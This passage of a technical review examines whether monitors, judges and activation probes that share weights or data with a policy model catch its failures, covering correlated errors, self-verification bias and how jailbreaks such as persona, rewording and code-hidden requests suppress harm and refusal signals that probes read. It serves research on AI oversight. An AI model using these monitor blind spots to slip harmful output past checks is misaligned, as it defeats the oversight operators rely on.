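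Models that share no weights can still make similar errors if they share training data. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) studied whether decision-making systems, such as those that screen applicants, all give bad outcomes to the same people. They tested the component-sharing hypothesis, which holds that sharing training data or models makes the systems' outcomes more alike. Sharing training data reliably made outcomes more alike. Sharing a foundation model, a large pretrained model that developers adapt to many tasks, had mixed effects that depended on the method of adaptation. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites this work as support for the hypothesis, but the support is much stronger for shared data than for shared models. An external monitor trained on the policy's data may therefore share more of the policy's errors than its separate weights suggest.

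### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

For language models, the largest comparison is the one by Kim and colleagues. They used the published answers of hundreds of models on two leaderboards and fitted a regression to find out which pairs agree most when both are wrong:

| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Agreement expected from random choice | 0.127 | 0.33 |
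| Average agreement when both are wrong | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Effect of the same company | +0.066 | +0.022 |
| Effect of the same base architecture | +0.076 | not included |
| Effect of both models being more accurate by one standard deviation | +0.050 | +0.135 |

Every pair of models on Hugging Face agreed more often than chance, as did 97.5% of pairs on Helm. On Hugging Face, where all the models are open, sharing both a company and an architecture added 0.14 to agreement, nearly three times as much as higher accuracy did. On Helm, accuracy had about six times the effect of a shared company, so two accurate models from rival companies would agree on more errors than two average models from the same company.

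Models from different companies can also make nearly identical errors. On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same option on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two. An operator who used one to monitor the other would have almost no independent check on its answers.

Goel and colleagues also found that errors become more alike as models improve. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in the same group from other developers. They measured similarity with their own metric, CAPA, which corrects for accuracy. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks, and the trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. Switching to Mamba, an alternative to the usual transformer architecture, did not seem to be enough to avoid the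 trend.

More accurate models could share more errors without working more alike, for at least two reasons. First, accurate models get the easy questions right, so their remaining errors come from questions with an especially tempting wrong option. Goel and colleagues checked for difficulty and found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, but Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their own measure treats all wrong options as equal. Second, the answer key may be wrong. Two models that both choose the truly correct option would then count as sharing an error, and such cases make up a larger share of better models' apparent errors. Neither explanation helps an operator who needs a second model to catch tempting errors.

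Both studies cover models from 2025 or earlier, which are much weaker than current ones. The newer models in Ron and colleagues' study, though from different vendors, still made the same mistake, but more than half of the programs that passed the tests had no failures. As models improve and make fewer errors, a larger share of those errors may be common to all of them.

Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring with 20 language models to compare firms that share one model with firms that use related ones. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If 20 firms decided independently, 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm picked a language model at random, the figure was about 20%, though some of these applicants may simply have been unsuitable. The figure rose somewhat when the firms picked only from one company's models, and rose much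 more when they all used the same model.

### Judges that pass familiar mistakes

When one model marks another's answers, it acts as a correctness gate, so overlapping errors directly weaken it. Kim and colleagues simulated judges that mark an answer as correct if it matches their own. These judges approved every wrong answer they shared, so they overrated nearly all models weaker than themselves, especially those from their own company. They also underrated stronger models, because they rejected correct answers to questions they got wrong.

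Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-form answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. They measured the models' similarity to the judges separately, on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Judges approved a larger share of answers from models more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this correlation reflects accuracy, since better models resemble the judges more and also deserve higher marks. With accuracy held constant, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and was statistically significant for every judge.

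As a judge, Qwen2.5-72B approved 71% of the free-form answers from its smaller sibling Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama 51%. If each model's free-form answers were as accurate as its multiple-choice ones, the judge must have approved at least 51% of Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers and at least 33% of Llama's. These conditional miss rates are minimums because they assume that the judge approved every correct answer.

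The correlations don't prove that similarity causes leniency. Goel and colleagues point out that a causal test would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable, and nobody yet has a good way to do this. A judge might also be lenient because it favours a sibling's writing style. A further question is whether a model that marks its own answers is especially likely to miss its own mistakes.

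Similarity also matters for a gate's training labels. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The larger model improved more when its errors overlapped less with the smaller one's. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after they controlled for the difference in accuracy. A gate may therefore learn more from labels written by a model unlike its backbone.

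### From two answers to an answer and a gate

These comparisons all involve systems that do the same task, so they apply almost directly to a gate that answers the question itself and blocks the policy's answer if the two differ. Most gates do a different task from the policy, so an input that is hard for the policy may be easy for a harm gate, and vice versa.

Eckhardt and Lee's model can be extended to cover this. Imagine that developers repeat the whole training process many times on the same data. Let θ(x) be the share of runs in which the policy fails on input x, and γ(x) the share in which the gate would let x through. Then

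P(both) = (mean of θ)(mean of γ) + Cov(θ, γ) + S

The covariance is positive if the policy and the gate tend to have trouble with the same inputs. S is the extra overlap that arises within a run, averaged over inputs. If the developers train the policy and the gate separately, S is zero, because the errors that vary from run to run are independent. If the two share a backbone that misrepresents x in a particular run, both may fail in that run, and S is positive. Errors that come from common training data recur in every run, so they count toward the covariance.

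*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, by Littlewood and Miller, models joint failures of programs written by different methods. They show that using different methods reduces the probability of joint failure. The covariance can even be negative, in which case the programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Take a policy with the failure rates from the earlier example, 0.41 on a hard tenth of inputs and 0.01 on the rest. Suppose the gate also misses 5% of inputs on average. The overlap depends on which inputs the gate finds hard:

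| Inputs that are hard for the gate | Joint failures, separate training | Highest possible with sharing | Conditional miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same tenth | 1.69% | 5% | 34% to 100% |
| All equally | 0.25% | 1.4% | 5% to 28% |
| A different tenth | 0.09% | 1.0% | 1.8% to 20% |

The third column is the average of the smaller of θ(x) and γ(x), because on any input the two can't fail together more often than either fails alone. Giving the gate a sufficiently different task therefore limits how much damage shared weights can do. In the last row, the gate catches 80% of the policy's failures even with the worst possible sharing, which is more than a separately trained gate catches in the first row.

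The heads in TreeNets and *NeuroTrails* learn from the same labels, so they belong in the first row, where sharing can do the most harm. A linear probe has less depth of its own than any of those heads, but it also learns from different labels, so we can't apply the 85% figure from *NeuroTrails* to it. Which row a harm gate belongs in probably depends on the type of input. A request in a language that neither the gate nor the policy handles well belongs in the first row. A role-play instruction that gets the policy to comply but doesn't hide the harmful content is closer to the last row.

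The formula also implies a limit on what an operator gains by replacing a probe with a separately trained monitor. The replacement removes S but leaves the covariance, and the students' programs shared no code but still had a tenfold excess of joint failures.

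## Do models overlook their own mistakes more than those of others?

When developers ask a language model to check its own answer, the policy and the gate share all their weights. This can work when checking is easier than solving. For example, solving a Sudoku requires search, while checking a finished grid only requires looking for repeated numbers. But if the model answered wrongly because its weights encode a false claim, the check will probably rely on the same claim.

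In experiments, models accept their own mistakes more often than other models' mistakes. The main reason seems to be that a model struggles to check any answer to a question it got wrong, not that it recognises an answer as its own.

### Separating self-preference from leniency

Suppose model A accepts 80% of its own wrong answers and model B accepts 50% of its own. Model A may favour its own answers, accept almost anything, or make more convincing mistakes than B. We can tell these explanations apart by having each model check the other's mistakes too. If A also accepts 80% of B's mistakes, and B accepts 50% of A's, then A is simply more lenient than B.

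*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on six small open models that answer questions about images. The models answered questions from five medical datasets. Each model then checked all 20,394 wrong answers, its own and the other models', for a total of 122,364 judgments. Each check used a fresh context and a prompt that didn't say which model had written the answer.

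When the models checked their own work, they accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers on average (the conditional miss rate of self-checking). Their balanced accuracy, the average of the rates at which they accepted correct answers and rejected wrong ones, was about 56%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Medical images may be unusually hard to check. In a smaller comparison, models accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points more often on medical images than on general ones.

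To isolate self-preference, Jin and colleagues fitted a regression that adjusts for how lenient each checker is and how convincing each model's mistakes are. All six models were still more likely to accept their own mistakes than other models' mistakes, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. At those ratios, a model that would accept another model's wrong answer half the time would accept its own 70% to 90% of the time.

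### Own answers or hard questions?

A checker's own mistakes are all on questions it got wrong, while other models' mistakes include some on questions it can answer, and those mistakes are easier to reject. A checker could therefore accept its own mistakes more often even if authorship made no difference. The regression adjusts for difficult questions, but it may not remove this effect completely because it assumes that a checker's trouble with a question is unrelated to whether it got that question wrong itself.

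Another experiment by Jin and colleagues used equal numbers of correct and wrong answers. On average, models accepted their own wrong answers 17.6 points more often than other models' wrong answers, and their own correct answers 10.5 points more often than other models' correct ones. We would expect both gaps if a model solves the question again and accepts answers that match its new solution. The preference was 7.1 points stronger for wrong answers, but this difference was not statistically significant for any single model after correction for multiple tests.

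In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) have a judge choose between its own wrong answer and a better answer from another model. They then replace the judge's answer with a third model's wrong answer to the same question and compare how often the judge votes for each wrong answer. On MMLU exam questions, Llama-3.1-8B voted for its own wrong answers 35.5% of the time, only 0.3 percentage points more often than for the replacements. Llama-3.3-70B voted for its own 65.4% of the time, 23.3 points more often than for the replacements.

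Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after this control. More of it tended to remain in larger models. The same doubt applies to judges that rank answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges ranked their own medical answers 1.22 positions closer to first than other judges ranked them.

Authorship has a much clearer effect when the model checks an answer within the same conversation. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, inserted identical errors either into the user's message or into the model's own unfinished reply, then let the model continue. He defines the blind spot as

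1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's reply) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

The average blind spot of 14 models without reasoning training was 64.5%. With a blind spot of this size, a model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors would recover from only 28% of the same errors in its own reply. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models could often detect the errors but didn't check for them unprompted.

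However, the researcher had planted most of these errors. When Tsui attributed models' own errors to the user, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Moving the check to a fresh context therefore removes the effect of authorship but leaves most of the model's real mistakes undetected.

*Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models rate an action as safer and more correct when the prompt presents it as their own, and that the bias is strongest for actions they have just generated. An agent that acts as its own gate, approving its next step in the same conversation, is judging an action it has just generated.

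### How much does checking improve the answers?

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine benchmarks covering logic, mathematics, common sense and factual knowledge. They measure the benefit of a checker by its verifier gain:

verifier gain = precision − solver accuracy

Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and the solver is the model that wrote the answers. Suppose a solver gets 60 of 100 questions right, and the checker accepts 54 of the correct answers and 20 of the wrong ones. Precision is then 54/74, or 73%, a gain of 13 points over the solver's 60% accuracy. Because precision is 1 minus the selective risk, the gain is how much the gate reduces the error rate among the answers users see.

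The checker's accuracy can be misleading. If the solver is right 90% of the time, a checker that accepts everything is also right 90% of the time, but its verifier gain is zero. Verifier gain also predicts the improvement when a solver keeps trying until the checker accepts an answer. In a test with 144 pairs of models, the predictions matched the actual improvement better with ten attempts than with three.

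Models gained the least from checking their own answers. Checking by another model of the same family helped slightly more, and checking by a model from another family had the most potential. More accurate models did not gain more from checking themselves. Compared with less accurate models, they accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families.

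Lu and colleagues also measured how similar two models' written solutions were. The more similar the solutions, the more wrong answers the checker accepted, both within and across model families. Goel and colleagues likewise found that judges are more lenient towards models whose errors resemble their own.

Checking other families may have an advantage partly because their answers are easier to check. A strong model's own answers contain few errors, so checking them can raise accuracy only slightly, by at most 5 points if it is already 95%. When the model checks other families, many of the solvers are weaker and make more obvious mistakes. The odds ratios from the medical experiment are stronger evidence of self-preference because they adjust for differences between solvers.

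Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reported more encouraging results on self-checking in an earlier paper, *Mind the Gap*. They measured how much accuracy improves when a model filters its own answers, as a share of the largest possible improvement. For example, going from 90% to 92% gains 2 of a possible 10 points, or 20%. With suitable checking prompts, this share grew steadily with the compute used to train the model.

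The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Song and colleagues found no such trend in the absolute improvement, which is closer to what verifier gain measures. They also tested only base models, which have had no further training to follow instructions or reason at length. Lu and colleagues found that this further training made Qwen models better solvers but more likely to accept their own wrong answers. The training also reduced the models' gains from checking their own answers and increased their gains from checking those of other model families.

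Lu and colleagues suggest that the gains may also be small because reasoning models have already checked their answers while solving. They searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 and 73% from DeepSeek, but only 1% to 2% from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A second check would then find little because the first had already missed the errors that remained. Knight and Leveson suggested that testing had a similar effect on their students' programs.

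Tsui's results give this explanation some support, since adding "Wait" led models to correct errors. But he also found that such words are very common in the training data of reasoning models, with a median of 30 or more per example in two datasets. Some of them may therefore be habits of style that don't accompany a real check. The explanation also doesn't account for why checkers from other families are lenient towards solvers that resemble them. Either way, a plain second check by the same reasoning model gives an operator little added protection.

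The benefit of self-checking also depends on the task. Both studies found almost none on factual questions, where checking an answer takes the same knowledge as producing it. Qwen-2 72B answered 41% of one set of trivia questions correctly, and filtering its own answers changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point. On small Sudoku puzzles, filtering raised the same model's accuracy from 9% to 26%. Smaller Qwen-2 models gained nothing on the puzzles, perhaps because even checking a solution was too hard for them.

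### A different checker or a stronger one?

*PROVE* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared self-checking with checking by another model on 8,048 answers to questions about medical images. Its method asks the checker several kinds of question about each answer and combines the results into a risk score. When GPT-5.4 checked all the answers, a randomly chosen wrong answer had an 82.1% chance of getting a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one (AUROC 0.821). When each model checked its own answers, the chance was 72.6% (AUROC 0.726).

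This comparison changes two things at once, because GPT-5.4 was also the best checker. The results for individual models are more informative:

| Model | Checking its own answers | Checking all four models' answers | GPT-5.4 checking this model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.801 | 0.821 | 0.801 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.648 | 0.689 | 0.844 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.645 | 0.735 | 0.799 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.642 | 0.712 | 0.836 |

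Every model was worse at checking its own answers than at checking the full set. This was true of Claude even though its answers were the easiest for GPT-5.4 to check, so they weren't difficult in general. But this drop was smaller than the differences in skill between models. GPT-5.4 was the best available checker even for its own answers, so an operator who replaced it with one of the other three for the sake of independence would have lost accuracy.

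Some simpler methods worked better when a model checked its own answers. One of them, SelfCheck, samples more answers and measures whether they agree with the original. Its AUROC on Claude's answers was 0.661 when Claude produced the samples and 0.612 when GPT-5.4 did. This is probably because a model's own samples show how uncertain it was, which another model's samples can't do.

Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, changed only the checker. Three small models each answered mathematics problems four times. When the four answers disagreed, a checker looked for errors in each solution, and a fixed rule then chose an answer. Compared with a majority vote, having each model check its own solutions lowered accuracy by 3.3, 2.3 and 2.2 points on three benchmarks, though the smallest loss could be due to chance. With the larger model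 gpt-oss-120b as the checker, accuracy rose by 5.0, 5.9 and 3.5 points.

They explain the result with a likelihood ratio, which is the share of correct answers a checker approves divided by the share of wrong answers it approves. For self-checking, the ratio was 1.6 on one benchmark and 1.3 on another. At a ratio of 1.6, approval raises the probability that an answer is correct from 50% to only 62%. The larger model's ratios on the same benchmarks were 47.5 and 11.8. At a ratio of 47.5, approval raises the probability from 50% to 98%.

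The small models often identified the relevant information but misused it. In one problem, a girl earns money for mowing the lawn only after the first four times. The model quoted this condition correctly, then approved a solution that paid her for every mowing. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't separate the effect of independence from that of strength, because gpt-oss-120b comes from a different family, is about ten to thirty times larger and has had reasoning training. Doing so would require comparing self-checking with checking by a different model of equal skill.

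### Asking the same model a narrower question

Hiding the answer from the checker might help. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) reports that models become more confident in their initial answer when they can see it, even without new evidence. But when Jin and colleagues had models solve medical questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers, the models repeated the same error, or gave an answer compatible with it, in 79.0% of cases and reached the correct answer in about 8%.

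Jin and colleagues therefore changed the question. Their method, MirageCheck, uses the same weights throughout and re-examines only the answers that the model has already accepted:

1. The model answers the original question again without seeing its first answer.
2. It compares the two answers without seeing the image, and writes a neutral question about what would distinguish them. If one answer places a lesion on the left and the other on the right, for example, the question would ask where the lesion is.
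3. In a new context, the model sees the image and this narrower question, but neither answer, and records what it observes.
4. In another new context, it sees the observation and both answers in random order, and decides which answer the observation supports. If this isn't the original answer, the system rejects the original.

The second answer serves only to identify what needs checking, and doesn't count as a vote. The averages below follow from the results that Jin and colleagues report for each dataset:

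| Check by the same model | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-check | 73% | 84% |
| Solving again without seeing the answer | 90% | 95% |
| Best earlier method | 59% | 74% |
| MirageCheck | 40% | 62% |

Jin and colleagues report that the gate accepted wrong answers 14.6 points less often than the best earlier method, although the averages here imply a difference of 19.4 points. By either figure, the gate accepted far fewer of the policy's errors with the same weights, so the overlap also depends on the gate's task.

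MirageCheck also rejects many more correct answers. The likelihood ratio of an approval, a measure used by Agrawal and colleagues, rises only from about 1.15 to 1.57, so an approval is still weak evidence that an answer is right. On the hardest dataset, MedXpert-QA, MirageCheck's balanced accuracy was slightly below that of an ordinary self-check. MirageCheck also takes several extra model calls for each answer it re-examines.

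The benefit is clearer when the model uses the checks as feedback. Over five rounds of checking and revising, ordinary self-checking reduced average accuracy from 41.2% to 38.6%, because models kept approving wrong answers and sometimes abandoned correct ones. With MirageCheck, accuracy stayed at 41.3%, and the share of initially wrong answers that the model accepted at some point fell from 88% to 43%.

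A further experiment shows why the narrower question helps and why its effect is limited. Jin and colleagues asked models to check statements about whether a marked region was in the left or right half of an image, or in the upper or lower half. The models gave correct verdicts in 48% of attempts without help, 44% when given the region's true coordinate on the wrong axis, and 57% when given the coordinate that settled the question. These small models therefore often failed even when they had the fact they needed.

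Different prompts can also catch different errors in text. Song and colleagues asked a model to check its mathematics in several ways and found that the results were only weakly correlated. For Qwen-2 72B, each of three methods improved accuracy by 2.1 to 2.5 points on its own, and accepting only the answers that passed all three improved it by 3.7 points.

Self-checking has worked considerably better in some settings. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models using Thought-ICS flagged 75.7% of their wrong answers and kept 74.9% of their correct ones, a conditional miss rate of about 24% and a likelihood ratio of about 3. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training on verification made even small models much more accurate at checking their own solutions, and also taught them to check another model's.

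## When can a gate that reads the policy's activations catch the policy's failures?

A probe reads the activations directly, so it may detect signs of failure that a model's written check of its own answer would miss because they never reach the output. Whether the activations contain such signs depends partly on where the failure arose.

### The branching argument

Let φ(x) be the activations that the shared backbone computes for an input x. The policy's output is h(φ(x)), where h stands for the policy's remaining layers, and the gate's score is r(φ(x)). Now take a harmful input x and a harmless input x′:

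- If φ(x) = φ(x′), then r(φ(x)) = r(φ(x′)) for every possible r. The gate must block both inputs or neither, however well its developers train it.
- If φ(x) ≠ φ(x′), some r gives the two inputs different scores, even if h treats them alike.

Suppose requests to the programmers' assistant have two features. The first, a, is 1 if the request is for ransomware and 0 otherwise. The second, b, is 1 if the request includes a role-play instruction. The assistant refuses plain requests for ransomware but complies when they come with role-play. At least three backbones could produce this behaviour:

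| Request | Backbone 1 | Backbone 2 | Backbone 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, plain | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| Harmless, role-play | (0, 1) | −1 | (0, 1) |
| Ransomware, plain | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) |
| Ransomware, role-play | (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 1) |

Backbone 1 passes on both features, a and b. The policy fails because its later layers refuse only when a − b exceeds 0.5, so a gate that blocks whenever a exceeds 0.5 catches every failure. Backbone 2 passes on only a − b, so the gate receives the same input for the request that defeats the policy as for a plain harmless one, and would have to block every plain harmless request to catch it. In backbone 3, the early layers don't detect the ransomware when it is requested through role-play, so the gate would have to block all role-play. The three assistants refuse exactly the same requests, so a developer can't tell from their behaviour which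 backbone she has.

Real activations rarely match exactly. Suppose backbone 3 represented role-play ransomware as (0.01, 1) on average instead of (0, 1), and the first number varied between requests with a standard deviation of 0.05. A threshold on that number that blocked 5% of harmless role-play would catch only about 7% of the ransomware requests, slightly more than the 5% it would catch if the backbone had lost the information completely.

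### Information that a small head can't read

A language model's activations almost always retain the information that distinguishes one prompt from another. Nearly all chat models are decoder-only transformers, and *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that such models almost surely give any two different prompts different activations at the last token. For a given pair of prompts, the squared distance between the two activation vectors is such a smooth function of the model's weights that it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a vanishingly thin set of weights. The paper rules out the first possibility by constructing weights for which the distance isn't zero. Random initial weights miss the thin set with probability one, and gradient descent doesn't move the weights into it.

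In billions of comparisons on six language models, no two prompts had the same activations. The guarantee that different prompts produce different activations can fail if developers round the weights to save memory, use activation functions that aren't smooth, or give two tokens identical starting vectors.

Nikolaou and colleagues can even recover the prompt. Given the activations at every position in one layer, their algorithm tries possible first tokens until one reproduces the first activation vector, then does the same for each later token. A gate could use this method to reconstruct a ransomware request word for word and pass it to a separate classifier. But the operator already has the text, so this would be a very slow way to build an external monitor. Even when the activations contain the harm, a probe can catch it only if a small head can extract it.

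The theorem is also less useful for correctness gates, because activations can preserve a question perfectly without containing its answer. If the model's weights encode the wrong year for a programming language's first release, the activations may not contain the right year.

If a linear probe fails, a larger head may still succeed. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a 2021 study in which, in several languages, a non-linear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than linear probes did. Researchers who study what models represent worry that a powerful probe may work out the answer itself instead of finding it in the activations. An operator who only wants to catch failures doesn't need to worry about this, although a larger head saves less compute.

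### Signs of error that the answer doesn't show

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained linear probes to predict whether a model's own answer was wrong. The probes worked best on the exact answer tokens, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. The table shows how well several scores separated right answers from wrong ones, measured by AUROC:

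| Score | Mistral 7B, trivia | Mistral 7B, maths | Llama 3 8B, trivia | Llama 3 8B, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest logit in the exact answer | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Asking the model if the answer is true | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the end of the reply | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Probe on the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

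The best probe beat the best score based on the model's outputs in all four columns, by 0.04 to 0.21. A probe at the end of the reply is simpler to build, but it sometimes did worse than the logits. Orgad and colleagues used another call to a language model to find the exact answer tokens, which adds to the compute the gate needs.

All the errors in this test are the policy's own, but AUROC doesn't show what share of them a gate would miss at a usable threshold. The probes also failed to transfer between tasks that need different skills. A probe trained on factual questions was no better than the logits at finding errors in judging the sentiment of film reviews. In some cases the activations distinguished the correct answer from wrong ones even though the model consistently gave a wrong one. Those errors arise after the branch, and a probe could catch them. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*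 (2026) also looks for such signals in the key words of the question.

A probe could predict a model's errors this well without detecting anything specific to that model. Questions that are hard for one model are usually hard for others, so signs of difficulty in any model's activations would help predict the errors. If the probe detects only this shared difficulty, a probe on a different model should do equally well.

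*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) compared two large models as predictors of whether Llama3-70B would answer exam questions correctly. After fine-tuning, Llama's own predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen2.5-72B's were right 78.2% of the time. Llama answers 78.3% of the questions correctly, so always predicting "correct" would do about as well, which limits what this comparison shows. When the predictors could also see Llama's answers, Qwen did better than Llama, probably because Qwen knows more of the correct answers.

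Xiao and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the records of eight language models. It predicted the errors of Llama-3.1-8B with an AUROC of 0.890, compared with 0.857 for a predictor trained only on that model's record. With selective risk limited to 5%, the predictor trained on all eight records allowed 30% more coverage than Llama3-70B's own confidence did. A separate model can therefore predict many of a policy's errors from text alone, though the policy's activations could still contain information that these predictors lack.

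In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the errors of three models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Each probe used either the model's own activations on the question or another model's. On full test sets, probes using the model's own activations did no better than probes using another model's in mathematics. The same was true on factual questions for two of the three models.

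The two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions. On those questions, a probe can predict one model's errors by predicting the other's, so Ashuach and colleagues also looked at only the questions that exactly one of the two models got right. On these factual questions, the policy's own activations had an advantage of about 5% for all three models. The advantage grew in deeper layers, which would fit with the model retrieving a stored fact as it processes the question. There was still no advantage on mathematics questions.

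When exactly one of two models is right, comparing their answers shows that they disagree but not which model is wrong. A shared gate that probes the policy could help decide, but only to a limited extent, because all the probes were much less accurate on these questions. Ashuach and colleagues probed only the end of the question, before the model had written an answer. Orgad and colleagues found their strongest signals later, at the exact answer tokens, so any advantage of a shared gate could be larger there.

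### Harmful requests that the policy accepts

For harm gates, there is more direct evidence that activations contain information the output doesn't show. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the formatting that follows it. The paper sorted requests without jailbreaks by whether they were harmful and whether the model refused them.

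When the policy accepted a harmful request, its activations at the end of the request resembled those for harmful requests it refused. A few tokens later, at the end of the formatting, they resembled those for harmless requests it accepted. So on these failures, the activations contained a sign of harm at the end of the request, and the policy's error arose afterwards.

Resemblance alone doesn't show that the first position represents harm, so the researchers took two directions in activation space, one separating harmful from harmless requests and the other separating refused from accepted ones. They then gave the model harmless requests and asked whether each could cause harm, to be answered with "Certainly" or "No". Pushing the activations along the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". The refusal direction mostly left the answer at "No", even though pushing along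 it made the model refuse ordinary requests.

Zhao and colleagues built a gate from the first position and tested it on prompts that had jailbroken the policy, so its miss rate is conditional on the policy having failed. On persuasion attacks against Qwen2, the gate, which shared the policy's backbone, missed 25% of the prompts, while Llama Guard 3, a separate harm classifier, missed 82.2%. The gate was also good at recognising harmless requests that the policy had wrongly refused, so it wasn't simply blocking more.

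Alotaibi and Ahmed found nearly the opposite with their middle-layer probe, which mostly blocked prompts that would have failed anyway. One possible reason is that different attacks act on different parts of the computation. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured the harm and refusal signals in Llama-3.1-8B for three kinds of successful attack:

| Attack | Harm signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Both signals during the reply |
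|---|---|---|---|
| DAN, which assigns the model a persona | Present | Suppressed | Strong |
| PAIR, which rewords the request | Suppressed | Present | Strong |
| CodeAttack, which hides the request in code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

A gate that reads the harm signal in the prompt could catch the persona attack but would probably miss the reworded requests and the code attack. Reading the refusal signal as well might catch the reworded requests. The code attack looks almost like a harmless prompt on both signals, so for a gate that reads only these signals, the fault is in the computation it shares with the policy.

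The branch point has a position in the text as well as a layer. Once the model starts to write harmful content, the signals appear even if they were missing from the prompt. A gate that keeps reading during the reply therefore has another chance to catch the failure, but only after the reply has begun.

The measurements cover the policy's own failures, but they aren't miss rates. Chua and colleagues measured the reply signals at the token position where they were strongest for each type of attack. A working gate would have to check every position, which gives harmless replies more chances to trigger it.

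Chua and colleagues used their findings to repair the policy instead of adding a gate. They fine-tuned it so that the harm and refusal signals appear together, which cut the average success rate of attacks on Llama by a factor of 4.67. If such training mainly fixes failures in which the harm signal is present, the remaining failures will be harder for a probe to catch.

A gate can also read several layers at once. In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, Liu, He and colleagues trained a probe on every layer of seven open models and altered harmful prompts. In some models, when text was added before the request, probes on early layers still detected the harm but those on later layers missed it, while text added after the request mainly disrupted probes on the middle layers. Because probes on different layers rarely failed on the same prompts, they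 combined a few of them into one gate, called Sentinel.

Sentinel missed half as many harmful prompts as the policy's own refusals did. The comparison doesn't show which prompts each one missed, so Sentinel could have missed anywhere from 0% to 50% of the prompts that the policy failed to refuse.

Another reason for caution is that the probe may have relied mostly on vocabulary. In Qwen3-4B, even the first layer after the embeddings separated harmful from harmless prompts well, and a layer that early has done little processing. The harmful training prompts described sexually explicit images, while the harmless ones described scenes at home.

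### Probes that detect wording

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested whether harm probes depend on wording. They trained probes on the last layer of models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, each using one set of harmful prompts and one set of harmless ones. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same sets, but they caught between 0% and 43% of harmful prompts from two unfamiliar sets. Larger models didn't help, and one probe on Llama-3.1-70B caught 0.5% of the prompts in HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests.

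Three further experiments explain the collapse:

- A simple classifier that counts words and short phrases, with no access to a language model, was 84% to 100% accurate on the familiar sets. Most of its results exceeded 95%, so these sets hardly test whether a probe detects anything deeper.
- The researchers replaced the harmful content but kept the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. When the researchers reworded the same harmless content, the probes flagged at most 17%.
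- On harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, the probes raised false alarms 40% to 80% of the time.

A probe like this will miss ransomware requests that are worded like ordinary questions. These disguised requests are also the most likely to get past the policy. But the misses are at least partly due to the training data. If all the harmful examples are phrased one way and all the harmless ones another, the probe can separate them by wording alone and doesn't have to use any deeper information in the activations. Wang and colleagues sorted their prompts by content, not by how the policy responded, so they didn't measure how often the probe misses the policy's own failures.

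The same doubt affects some of the evidence for hidden signs of harm. The accepted requests in Zhao and colleagues' first experiment stated their purpose openly, so a classifier that only counts words might have flagged many of them too. The persuasion result is harder to explain this way, since Llama Guard reads the same words and missed most of the prompts.

### Probes trained on varied data

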